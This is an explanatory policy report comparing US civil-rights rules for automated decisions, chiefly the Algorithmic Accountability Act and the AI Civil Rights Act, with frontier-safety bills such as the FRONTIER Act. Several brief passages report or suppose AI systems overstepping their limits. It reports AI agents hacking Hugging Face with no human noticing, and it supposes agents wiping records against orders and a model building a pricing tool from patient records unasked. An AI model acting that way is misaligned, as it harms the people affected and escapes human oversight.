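# Can civil-rights rules for automated decisions serve as a template for governing advanced AI risk?

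## What are the two kinds of AI law being compared?

American lawmakers have written or proposed two kinds of rules for artificial intelligence (AI), each in response to a different sort of harm. The first harm is a pattern of unequal decisions by a system doing the job it was bought for. For example, a bank's scoring model may turn down Black loan applicants more often than white ones, without anyone at the bank wanting that result or perhaps even noticing it. The second is harm from a system acting outside its job, such as an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, entering a computer system that nobody told it to touch.

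Civil-rights rules for automated decisions cover choices about people, such as whether a bank approves a loan. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill, would make large companies assess the automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and report on them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal consumer-protection agency. Frontier-safety rules cover dangers from the most capable AI models, including AI agents. The civil-rights bill already provides for assessments, reports, a public registry and an enforcer. The question is whether Congress could extend these to frontier safety instead of creating a new system.

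### Discrimination without intent

Federal civil-rights law has long recognised two theories of discrimination. Under disparate treatment, a plaintiff must prove intentional discrimination. Disparate impact covers a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. *Disparate Impact in Name Only*, by the law firm Hunton, traces the second theory to the Supreme Court's reading of Title VII, the job-discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The founding case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), concerned a power company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs without showing that the diploma had much to do with the work. Congress wrote disparate impact into statute in 1991.

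The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a House bill whose text appears in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), spells out the usual steps for deciding whether a disparity is unlawful. Suppose the bank approves 70 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants. The bank must then show that its model is necessary to some substantial and legitimate interest, such as avoiding defaults. The gap is unlawful if the bank can't show this, or if another model would serve the same interest with a smaller gap. A bank can compare alternative models far more easily than alternative ways for its loan officers to judge applicants.

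Discrimination is hard to prove once a model makes the decision. The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) describes two ways hiring tools discriminate. A tool trained on a mostly young and male workforce can learn to prefer similar applicants. It can also rely on stand-ins for age or race, such as graduation year or zip code, even when nobody enters age or race into the system. An applicant sees only her own refusal, but the pattern shows up across thousands of applications, and the company holds those records. Sometimes the company cannot see the pattern either. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which other federal agencies joined, warned that even the developer may not understand how some systems work internally.

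The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, describes a 2019 study of a tool for identifying high-risk patients. The tool gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally at risk, a disparity that nobody could have detected from one patient's score. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, and the tool's predictions reproduced that pattern.

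The AI Civil Rights Act would make the plaintiff's task somewhat easier. It presumes that an algorithm is a single practice, so a plaintiff need not identify which input caused the gap unless the company proves that the parts are separable. But a lawsuit still comes after the harm, and somebody has to suspect the harm first. Reformers therefore borrowed impact assessments from environmental law, which make the company that holds the data responsible for checking for harm. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the likely effects of a project such as a dam and compare alternatives before they build, though it does not forbid harmful projects.

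Supporters of this approach point to harm that is already happening. In *Considering a New 'Civil Rights Approach to AI'* (Hendrix, 2025), Frank Torres of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 organisations, said that most of the AI harms his group had seen came from unfair or biased treatment. Developers and their business customers argue over which of them should answer for a bad system, but Torres said this makes no difference to the person who doesn't get the loan.

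Federal agencies are now abandoning disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which polices job discrimination, ordered its investigators to close every pending disparate-impact charge. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page now states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Under the new rule, the bank with the 20-point gap is in violation only if someone designed or applied its criteria as a deliberate proxy for race. Other agencies have dropped disparate impact from their rules. The Small Business Administration did so on 29 September, according to the National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says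 Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent*.

The administration makes both statutory and constitutional arguments. The CFPB says its rule has to match the words of the statute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone, regardless of the employer's intent. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that for 50 years regulators and courts read the credit act to allow disparate-impact claims, and that Congress amended the act several times without overriding that reading. It also points to a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

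Lenders have had to follow the CFPB's revised rule since July, but two lawsuits seek to overturn it. Briefing in the earlier case continues until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Rouzer (2026) announced the more recent lawsuit on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Plaintiffs can still use the doctrine in mortgage cases, in private suits under Title VII and under a number of state laws. Hunton also notes that federal agencies keep using statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, so the numbers in an impact assessment would still matter in court. But a bank that found a gap in its credit-card approvals would have less reason under federal law to close it than it had two years ago.

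### Danger from capability and autonomy

The frontier-safety approach starts from general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers do not build for any one of them. The same model can draft a cover letter, debug code and explain a chemistry paper. By contrast, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes automated decision systems as relatively simple tools that make predictions for a narrow purpose. An agent is typically a general-purpose model with tools attached. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

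The argument over these systems is mostly about two risks. Capability risk is the risk of severe harm from what a model can do or help someone do, such as mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Autonomy risk is the risk of severe harm from an AI system that acts outside its instructions or its developer's control. A system can pose one risk without the other. For example, a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be following its instructions, and an agent needs no rare skill to wipe a company's records against orders.

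In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two House members cited the hack as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks on their own, with no human noticing or stepping in. In May 2025, the California committee had called frontier risks "speculative and remote" for the moment, in contrast to the common harms of decision systems. That judgment is out of date for cyberattacks, but it may still be fair for the worst outcomes the committee had in mind, which it described as catastrophic or even existential.

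Frontier-safety rules concentrate on the companies that train the models. Few companies can afford to train the most capable ones, and a model can have a dangerous ability before any customer has chosen a use for it. The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish certain facts about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. Under the AI Civil Rights Act, by contrast, a bank or an employer that uses someone else's algorithm would have evaluation duties of its own.

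A developer could be subject to both kinds of law for the same product. In a letter to Senate leaders, Common Cause and others (2026) cite research by the National Fair Housing Alliance, which found that leading commercial language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with less economic opportunity. That is an ordinary civil-rights harm, but it came from general-purpose systems, the sort of model that frontier bills cover.

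### What triggers a duty

Use-based regulation, such as the AI Civil Rights Act, applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose. The bill's duties apply to a "consequential action", which the text in AGORA defines as an act likely to have a material effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, such things as employment, housing, credit or health care. The bill would cover software that ranks job applicants, but presumably not the same software used to rank entries in an office photo contest. Torres explained the reasoning behind this kind of rule in his interview with Hendrix, saying that a tool that predicts whether a shopper wants shoes is the wrong tool for a judge who is setting bail.

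Model-based regulation applies to a model because of its properties, regardless of how anyone uses it. By Saxena's account, the FRONTIER Act is model-based, because its obligations would depend on what a system can do. Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of the company's own characteristics. The FRONTIER Act is also an example of this, since WLRN reports that its audits and assessments would depend on the size of a developer's revenue and resources. The two accounts are compatible, because a bill can use a model's abilities to define the frontier and a company's size to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. The Algorithmic Accountability Act also has a size threshold, but a large company would have to assess only those systems that feed into decisions about matters such as credit or housing.

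Every trigger misses some cases. A list of uses omits those nobody anticipated and barely covers a model that has no use yet. A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to measure capability. A size threshold misses a small company with a dangerous model, but it can cover everything a large developer does, including its work with unreleased models.

Congress has already tried to distinguish regulating models from regulating uses. The discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws on how developers build models. That provision would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would have left in place generally applicable civil-rights statutes and state rules on how people use AI.

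### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. The Senate version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, S. 2164, went to the Commerce Committee on 25 June 2025 with eight sponsors, all Democrats. The House version, H.R. 5511, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 19 September 2025. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on either bill after these referrals, and no later hearing or vote had turned up by early December 2026. Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, on 2 December 2025. It was still pending in July 2026, when Senator Edward Markey included it in a wider AI agenda described in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights*.

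Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Both chambers will be more receptive then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the incoming Senate.

Most of the recent activity, though, is on the frontier side. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, where S. 2164 has sat for over a year, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier-safety laws. Markey thinks this emphasis is wrong because the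 conversation has dwelt on the next breakthrough while algorithms already decide who gets a home or a loan. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, and has suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry.

The question of whether civil-rights laws and institutions could work for frontier AI can be divided into three narrower ones that evidence can answer. The first is whether legal definitions written for decisions about individual people cover general-purpose models or agents at all. The second is whether the methods would work. Comparing approval rates across groups can show that a lender is biased, but it is far from obvious that a similar study would reveal that a model can break into a network. The third is whether the institutions can act in time, when the enforcer relies on companies' own reports and a developer may already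 be running the model internally.

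## What would the Algorithmic Accountability Act make a company do?

Suppose a retail chain with $2 billion in annual sales gets 200,000 job applications a year, and its recruiters have always read them all. The chain wants to buy a tool that scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and recruiters will read only those that score above 60. The seller is a software company with $12 million in annual sales. Under S. 2164, the Senate version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, both companies would have to study how the tool affects applicants and report to the FTC. The text of S. 2164 on Congress.gov leaves many details to the FTC, which would have two years to issue regulations. Companies would then have two more years to prepare.

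### Which companies the bill covers

The scoring tool is an automated decision system because it uses computation and its result serves as a basis for a decision. The definition covers ordinary statistics as well as machine learning, and excludes only background technology, such as web hosting and data storage, that does not influence the outcome. Hiring is a critical decision because it concerns access to employment. The chain's whole screening procedure, including the cut-off of 60 and whatever the recruiters do afterwards, is an augmented critical decision process. It would be one even if a recruiter made every final choice, since the score need only be one basis for the decision.

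Section 2(7) has one test for companies that make critical decisions and another for their suppliers. A company that uses an augmented critical decision process is a covered entity if it averaged more than $50 million in annual receipts over three tax years, or had more than $250 million in equity value. A smaller company qualifies if it handles identifying information about more than one million people, households or devices in order to build or run automated decision systems. A mailing list of two million customers would not count unless the company used it to build or run such a system. The retail chain qualifies on its receipts alone.

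The software company is well below $50 million, but a supplier is a covered entity if it has more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity and sells a system that it expects a company of the chain's size to use for critical decisions. A small supplier may not know which of its customers are large enough to be covered, so the chain would have to disclose its status to the software company. The thresholds rise with inflation, and a company that shrinks below them remains a covered entity for three years.

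The bill leaves a large gap because it applies only to companies within the FTC's jurisdiction, and section 5(a)(2) of the FTC Act excludes banks, federal credit unions and airlines, among others. A bank that scores loan applicants would therefore have no duties under the bill, but a mortgage company that isn't a bank would have them. The firm that sold the bank its scoring model might still be a covered entity, because the supplier test depends on the customer's size and use of the system and does not clearly require the customer to be under FTC jurisdiction.

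The bill defines "deploy" to include using a system and offering it for sale. The chain and the software company would therefore both have to assess the tool, and the chain would also have to assess its own screening procedure. The sales contract could not release either company from its duty.

### What the companies must study

Section 4 begins with the process that the tool will replace. Before switching the tool on, the chain must evaluate how its recruiters have screened applicants so far, including any known harms or failures, such as favouring graduates of universities they knew. It must also record why it needs the tool and what it hopes to gain. A biased tool can still be an improvement if the recruiters were more biased, but the chain can't claim that without examining what they did.

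The chain must also consult people inside and outside the company, "to the extent possible". The bill's examples include employees, ethics teams, technical experts and advocates for affected groups. Suppose a disability-rights group recommends that the tool ignore gaps in employment, since many applicants have them because of illness. The chain may reject this advice, but it must record the recommendation and its reasons for not following it. It must also record what data or systems the group could examine and whether it had any financial agreement with the group.

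The companies must also keep testing their privacy protections, following federal standards where these exist. They must review how long they keep résumés and scores, how well they secure them, and whether they should use methods such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to data so that nobody can infer much about any one individual. They must test how well the tool performs in trials and in actual use, and compare the results. If they skip any of these performance tests, they must explain why.

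Companies must write down what good performance means, but they choose the definition, which is a weakness. The software company might define success as agreement with recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters preferred men, a tool that also favored men would look accurate. The patient-risk tool that the California committee described had a similar flaw, because it reproduced a history of lower spending on Black patients.

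A separate check for differences between groups could catch the problem. The companies must evaluate whether the tool performs differently by characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability and veteran status, and by combinations of them. Here is why combinations matter. Suppose that the chain tests the tool on 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups:

| | Score above 60 | Share |
|---|---|---|
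| Younger men | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Older men | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Younger women | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Older women | 20 of 100 | 20% |

Men and women both pass 30% of the time, and so do younger and older applicants. An analyst who compared only men with women, or only younger with older applicants, would find no disparity, even though older women pass half as often as older men.

This duty extends only to characteristics "for which the covered entity has information", and the chain may never have asked applicants about their religion or disabilities. A company that estimates characteristics from stand-ins such as ZIP codes must describe its method. The bill does not specify how large a difference is too large, or whether to compare pass rates or error rates, which can lead to different conclusions about the same tool.

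The companies must also record where the tool's data came from, how it was labelled or cleaned, whether the people in it gave informed consent, how well it represents the population the tool will be used on, and what alternatives the companies considered. For a résumé tool, these records could show that most of the training examples came from one industry, or from people employers had already hired. The software company is much more likely than the chain to have this information.

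The Act also covers what companies do with their findings. They must train relevant staff about harms that similar systems have caused and consider whether to restrict some uses. For example, the software company might conclude that nobody should use its applicant-screening tool to choose which employees to lay off, and write this into the licence.

The chain must assess how far it gives applicants notice of the tool, a way to opt out, an explanation of their scores and a chance to correct errors or appeal. But section 4 does not require it to offer any of these. If the chain has no appeals process, an accurate assessment would record that. An explanation would include which factors, if different, would have changed the decision. The chain must also document complaints and what it did about them. Congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation, lists notice and opt-out options among the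 House version's gains for consumers, but the Senate text, at least, does not guarantee them.

Finally, the companies must look for any "likely material negative impact" on applicants, measure it, and document what they did to reduce it. The bill mentions taking a system off the market as one possible response. If a company leaves a harm in place, it must explain which compelling, non-discriminatory interest justifies the harm and why it can't serve that interest by other means. This resembles a company's defence in a disparate-impact case, but here the company writes the explanation for its own files.

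The chain must also attempt to eliminate or mitigate, in a timely manner, any likely harm from its screening process that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's life. If it discovered the low pass rate for older women, it could not just record the problem and carry on. But the chain only has to make an attempt, so a change that narrows the gap without closing it might be enough. The wording refers to harm from an augmented critical decision process, which is the chain's hiring procedure. It does not mention harm from an automated decision system, which is what the software company sells, so it is unclear whether that company would have to fix anything.

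### When a company cannot complete the assessment

If a company attempts one of these tasks and finds it infeasible, it may instead record that and its reasons under section 4(a)(12). The bill gives four examples of acceptable reasons: the company lacks information about a system that another firm developed, it doesn't know how its customers are using a system, the demographic data it needs is too sensitive to collect, or the necessary technology doesn't exist yet.

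Some such provision is necessary, because a law can't sensibly punish a company for failing to do the impossible. But with the résumé tool, both companies could report truthfully and still nobody would have found out whether the tool treats Black applicants worse. The chain could report that it can't evaluate the training data, because the software company treats it as a trade secret. The software company could report that it can't evaluate the effect on applicants, because it doesn't know that the chain has set the cut-off at 60. Both could report that they can't compare pass rates by race, because neither collects applicants' race.

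The FTC could address this when it writes the regulations. The bill directs the agency to consider that a company may need information from the developer of a system it uses, but doesn't explicitly require the developer to provide it. The FTC would also see each company's list of infeasible tasks. If hundreds of employers gave the same excuse about the same supplier, the agency would know where the problem was. But the bill allows the FTC to accept incomplete reports, and a company's staff will usually know much better than the agency's whether a test was infeasible or merely expensive.

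### Who sees the results

The company would keep the full impact assessment. Under Section 4(c), it would not have to give the FTC or the public anything from the assessment except what belongs in the summary report. The chain would have to send the FTC a summary report before it first uses the tool and every year after that. The FTC would then publish a smaller set of facts in a searchable public repository.

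| | Full assessment | Summary report | Repository entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | The company | The FTC and, in private, certain other federal agencies | Anyone |
| How long or how often | The company keeps it until three years after it stops using the system | Before deployment, then yearly | The FTC updates the repository quarterly |
| Differences between groups | Included | Included | Not required |
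| Likely harms and steps to reduce them | Included | Included | Not required |
| Reasons for leaving a harm in place | Included | Not required | Not required |
| Outside advice the company rejected | Included | Not required | Not required |
| Complaints from applicants | Included | Not required | Not required |
| Tasks the company found infeasible | Included | Included | Not required |
| Sources of data | Included | Included | Included where possible |
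| How to contest a decision | Included | Included where a method exists | Link to instructions, where they exist |

From a summary report, the FTC would learn the chain's test results, including the low pass rate for older women if the chain had found it. It might not learn that the disability-rights group had warned about employment gaps, or that 300 applicants had complained. The bill lets the FTC require further information that it considers essential for consumer protection, and leaves its other legal powers intact. Section 4(c) therefore probably would not stop the FTC from demanding the full assessment in an investigation, though it would first need a reason to investigate.

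A rejected applicant could look the chain up in the repository and learn that it uses an automated system in hiring, roughly what kind of measure it uses to judge performance, and where to appeal if the chain allows appeals. She would probably not learn that people like her pass half as often as others. She might not even learn which tool the chain uses, since the bill requires the FTC to consider what information, "if any", to publish about specific systems. The FTC would also publish an annual report, containing only overall trends, statistics and anonymised lessons. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*, a summary of the House version, overstates what the public would get when it describes companies as filing "public reports" with the FTC.

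This makes one of the sponsors' aims hard to achieve. According to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025), which announced the House version, the legislation is meant to make large companies assess their systems, create transparency about when and how companies use them, and empower consumers to make informed choices. The Senate text provides strong support for the first two aims but much less for the third, because a job applicant who can't see the results and has no right to opt out has few choices to make. In the same announcement, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America praised the bill for addressing the "vast information imbalance" between individuals and the organisations that use AI. The summary reports would correct some of that imbalance, but mostly for the FTC's benefit.

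### What the bill leaves out

The FTC would not have to approve anything. The bill contains no waiting period, so the chain could file its first summary report and start using the tool the same day, even if no one at the agency had read the report. The bill also sets no minimum standard for the tool.

Companies also would not have to report incidents as they happen. Suppose a faulty software update in March makes the tool reject everyone who graduated before 1990. The chain would have to try to fix the problem promptly and would have to document it. But S. 2164 would not require the chain to tell the FTC until the next annual report, which might be ten months away, and by then the tool could have rejected thousands of people.

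The bill also does not require an independent audit. In the duties it places on companies, it lists independent auditing only as one example of how they might consult stakeholders. The chain could ask advocates for feedback instead and never let an outsider test the tool.

Only the FTC and state officials could enforce the bill. The rejected applicant could complain to her state's attorney general, who could sue on behalf of the state's residents, but she could not bring her own case under S. 2164. She could still sue under Title VII or a state civil-rights law, because the bill displaces neither. Her lawyers would probably ask the court to make the chain hand over its impact assessment, and section 4(c) does not clearly protect the document. The prospect of disclosure could make the assessment very useful to her, but it could also give the chain a reason not to look too closely for problems.

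A company violates S. 2164 by failing to assess, report, consult or attempt to mitigate. The bill does not prohibit a discriminatory result, so a company that properly took all of these steps could fully comply even if a gap between groups remained. Whether the gap was lawful would depend on other statutes, and federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules in those statutes.

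Business critics think even this is too much. Congress.wiki warns that the House version's assessments and record-keeping would burden small businesses most, that disclosures might expose proprietary information, and that vague terms would leave companies unsure of their obligations. The first concern is overstated for the smallest businesses, since most companies below $5 million in receipts would be exempt, but a supplier with $6 million and three large customers would have almost the same duties as a very large company. Disclosure seems a modest risk, because the FTC must try to minimise commercial harm when it designs the repository. The complaint about vagueness is a good one, since the Senate bill leaves the FTC to define even what counts as affecting "access to or the cost, terms, or availability of" a job or a loan. Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic and Republican Lawmakers Introduce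 Two Opposing AI Bills* contrasts Clarke's bill with one from Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, who wants a national framework that would limit regulatory barriers.

### How the House bill and the AI Civil Rights Act differ

H.R. 5511, the House version, keeps the size thresholds, the summary reports and the repository. The main change is that it uses a single term, "covered algorithm", where the Senate bill distinguishes the automated decision system from the augmented critical decision process around it. Congress Docket, another site that summarises bills, describes a covered algorithm as a computational process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, AI or similar techniques and affects consequential actions, for example by ranking information or helping a person decide.

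The change could matter for simple tools. Suppose the chain replaced scoring with a filter that rejected any résumé without the words "forklift licence". The Senate bill would cover the filter because it uses computation and its result is a basis for a decision. The House bill might not, because it is doubtful that searching for two words is similar to machine learning. On the other hand, a single term could settle whether the software company has to fix problems in its tool. Congress Docket's summary describes the House duty to mitigate harm without limiting it to the process in which a customer uses the algorithm.

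The AI Civil Rights Act differs much more, because it would ban discrimination directly. A September 2025 draft of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit companies from selling or using an algorithm in a way that causes or contributes to a disparate impact and so denies people equal enjoyment of goods, services or opportunities. The chain would have to justify the low pass rate for older women, and the bank would have to justify its gap in loan approvals. The software company could also be liable. The draft's definitions of a developer and a deployer set no revenue threshold, so a supplier with $3 million in sales would have to comply, although S. 2164 would usually not cover it.

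The bill also has a private right of action, so the rejected applicant could sue under it herself. According to Congress.wiki, companies could face large statutory damages, which are sums the law sets in advance so that a plaintiff doesn't have to prove exactly how much she lost. That is a much bigger financial threat than a duty to file reports, and it would come from applicants as well as the government. The draft's ban does not apply when a company uses an algorithm solely to test it for discrimination, so the chain could run such tests and find a gap without violating the ban.

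Under the AI Civil Rights Act, the software company would have to make a preliminary evaluation of whether harm was plausible before offering the tool for sale. If it was, the company would have to hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation of the tool's design, training data and test results. The auditor could not have helped to build the tool or have any financial interest in a company that sells or uses it, apart from routine fees for the audit. But the software company would make the preliminary judgment itself, and if it concluded that no harm was plausible, it would have to send the FTC a written explanation but would not have to hire an auditor.

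## Would a general-purpose model or an AI agent be covered?

The retail chain's résumé tool is easy to classify because its maker built it to score job applicants. Developers build general-purpose models for many uses and may never learn what most customers do with them. The Congress.gov text of S. 2164, the Senate bill, contains a very broad definition that covers almost any general-purpose model, but a second requirement excludes most of them.

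The definition of an automated decision system is broad, because the system's output need only be a basis for some decision. If a shop manager asks a chatbot which printer to buy and takes its advice, the chatbot meets the definition. The sponsors wanted the definition to include language models. Senator Ron Wyden's office said in *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the bill's previous version applied to "new generative AI systems used for critical decisions". The definition's wording has not changed since at least 2022, when it appeared in *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022), from Senator Baldwin's office.

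The bill's exclusion for background technology, or "passive computing infrastructure", would not exempt the model's developer. A data centre that only runs a hiring model is exempt, but the model is not, because its output affects who gets an interview. The bill's examples of passive infrastructure include cybersecurity, so a company might claim that an AI agent that searches networks for flaws is exempt. That argument should fail if the agent influences a decision, such as by flagging a loan applicant as a fraudster. The exemption usually won't matter, though, because an agent that scans a network makes no critical decision.

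Coverage depends mainly on whether a system is linked to a critical decision. A company that uses a system must assess it only if the system helps to make one. A supplier must assess a system only if it developed the system for critical decisions by large companies or "reasonably expects" a large company to use the system that way.

### A model that ranks job applicants

Suppose the chain cancels its order for the résumé tool and rents a general-purpose model through an API, which lets the chain's software send text to the model and get a reply. The chain's engineers instruct the model to rank each week's applicants for cashier jobs, and recruiters interview the top 50. Under sections 2(1) and 2(7)(A)(i), the chain would have to assess this process. It would have the same duty if the model only summarised résumés and recruiters relied on the summaries. Adler, Jain and colleagues (2023) mention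 a tool of this kind in their comments for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

Whether the developer is covered depends on section 2(7)(A)(ii). It offers the model commercially, which counts as deploying it, and its receipts are far above $5 million. It did not develop the model for hiring, so it is covered only if it reasonably expects a large customer to use the model for a critical decision. If it only has to expect this of some customer, every major developer is covered, because among thousands of business customers at least one is almost certain to rank applicants or screen tenants. If it must expect this of a particular customer, a developer that sells access through a web form and asks no questions might not be covered.

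Part of the argument in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) favours the developer of a general-purpose model. The maker of a single-purpose tool often works closely with its customer and knows the final use. A general-purpose developer cannot foresee many of the final uses, and the law rarely makes people liable for what they could not foresee. For example, telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. But hiring is a well-known use, and the same paper lists it with lending and housing among the decisions for which people already use generative AI.

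The developer is probably covered, because the bill refers to use by "any person, partnership, or corporation" of the right size and does not require the supplier to know which one. The chain would not have to say what it used the model for when it told the developer that it was a covered entity.

The developer would then have to study its model as a hiring tool without knowing what instruction the chain had written, and could report some tasks as infeasible. Adler and colleagues recommend giving each company duties that match the degree and type of control it has. On that principle, the developer would study the effects of its training, and the chain would study its instruction and its decision to interview only 50 people. Neither company would have to find out whether the same model could help someone break into a network.

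### An assistant whose terms forbid hiring decisions

The developer also sells a chat assistant, and its terms of use forbid using it for decisions about hiring, credit or housing. A recruiter at the chain ignores the terms, pastes in 30 résumés and asks for the best five. The chain is still responsible for its own hiring process. The hardest of these questions is whether the developer has any duty.

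Terms of use do not exempt a system from S. 2164. Under section 3(a)(2), private agreements do not excuse a violation, and under section 4(a)(6), a ban on certain uses is something a company should consider when it assesses a system. The terms still matter as evidence of what the developer expects. A developer that looks for forbidden uses and closes the accounts responsible could fairly say that it does not expect large employers to choose applicants with its assistant. That claim would not be credible if its sales staff were pitching the assistant to recruiters.

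Many developers might write the ban but do little to enforce it. "Reasonably expects" could refer to what the developer actually expects, or to what a sensible company in its position would expect. If only actual expectations count, the bill would discourage monitoring, because a developer that monitors its users will find the recruiters and acquire a duty that a rival can avoid by not looking. The FTC would have to publish guidance on who is a covered entity, and that guidance should explain "reasonably expects."

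Colorado has addressed general-purpose models more directly. It replaced its 2024 law on automated decisions, and according to the National Law Review, the new law excludes a general-purpose language model only if its use policy prohibits using it for consequential decisions and nobody has specifically configured or marketed it for that purpose.

### A coding agent and a research agent

A software firm with $300 million in revenue uses an AI agent to write, test and repair the code of a photo-editing app. The agent is an automated decision system, because programmers rely on its test results to decide whether to accept a change. But those results don't determine anyone's access to a job, a loan or anything else listed in section 2(8), so the firm would have no duty to assess the agent, even if the agent often deleted customers' photos.

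The answer could change if managers ranked programmers by how often each had to correct the agent and promoted those at the top. The firm would have to assess that ranking, because Section 2(8)(B) covers "employment, workers management". If the agent wrote loan-approval software for a mortgage company, the bill would cover the software but probably not the agent, because the company would make its decisions with the software.

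Sections 3(b)(1)(D) and (E) require covered entities to file summary reports on "any" automated decision system. A large firm that screens applicants with software is already a covered entity, so those words, read alone, would require it to report on its coding agent too. The better reading is that it doesn't have to, because a summary report consists mostly of material from an impact assessment, and the firm would not have to assess the agent.

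S. 2164 would not cover an AI developer's best agent if the developer kept it to itself and used it to design experiments and train new models. Unlike a law about products on sale, the bill treats internal use as deployment, because section 2(9) defines "deploy" to include "use". The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke likewise describes the House version as covering systems that companies "use and sell". But the research agent still falls outside S. 2164, because choosing the next experiment is not a decision about anyone's job or home. The FTC could not easily change this by regulation, since it may add only critical decisions about services, programmes or opportunities that affect an individual's life about as much as those already listed.

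The answer is less certain if the developer plans to sell the agent next spring and expects employers to use it in hiring. Section 3(b)(1)(A)(i) covers a deployed system that the company expects others to use for critical decisions, and the developer has already deployed the agent internally. Read literally, the bill would require a report to the FTC before internal use began, months before any employer could use the agent. The government would get unusually early notice of a new frontier model, but in a report about hiring. A court might well decide that Congress did not intend this result.

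### Dean Ball's dentist

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that impact assessments suit single-purpose systems but not tools whose uses nobody knows in advance. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, he accepts that an assessment may be sensible for a bank that trains a simple model on its old loan records. Those records may reflect past discrimination. Until 1974, for example, a bank could refuse a woman a loan unless a man co-signed. The bank knows exactly what the model is for, and introducing it already takes so much time and money that some extra paperwork does little harm.

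Ball then imagines a dentist who owns a small practice and tries a new general-purpose model for invoices and routine forms. In under a minute, the model completes the forms and designs a system that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80%. Then, without being asked, it builds a pricing model from patient records that could raise revenue by 11 to 14%. The new prices could affect access to health care, so Ball thinks the dentist would have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan.

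The dentist would have to state the system's purpose and intended uses in the assessment before she could use it, but she has very little idea what the system can do and can only find out by using it. Ball expects larger businesses to respond by forbidding employees to experiment, monitoring how they use AI and sticking to one plan for too long. He would exempt generative foundation models completely and restrict the laws to intentional discrimination.

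Much of this depends on Colorado's 2024 act, from which Ball took his legal wording. S. 2164 would not apply to a small independent practice, whose receipts would be far below $50 million. Even Colorado made an exception for some small businesses. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* reports that certain businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not have to write impact assessments or run risk programmes. According to HR Dive, one condition was that the business did not train the AI on its own data. The dentist could probably have used this exception, but she might have lost it once the model built a pricing tool from her patients' records.

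The timing is also less of a problem than Ball suggests. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) treated a system as high-risk if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Completing an invoice is not a consequential decision. The act also excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", though a model intended for almost anything probably would not qualify. The dentist could have used the model on forms for months and studied its proposed prices without charging them to anyone. She would have needed an assessment only when she adopted the prices, and by then she would have known what the pricing model was for.

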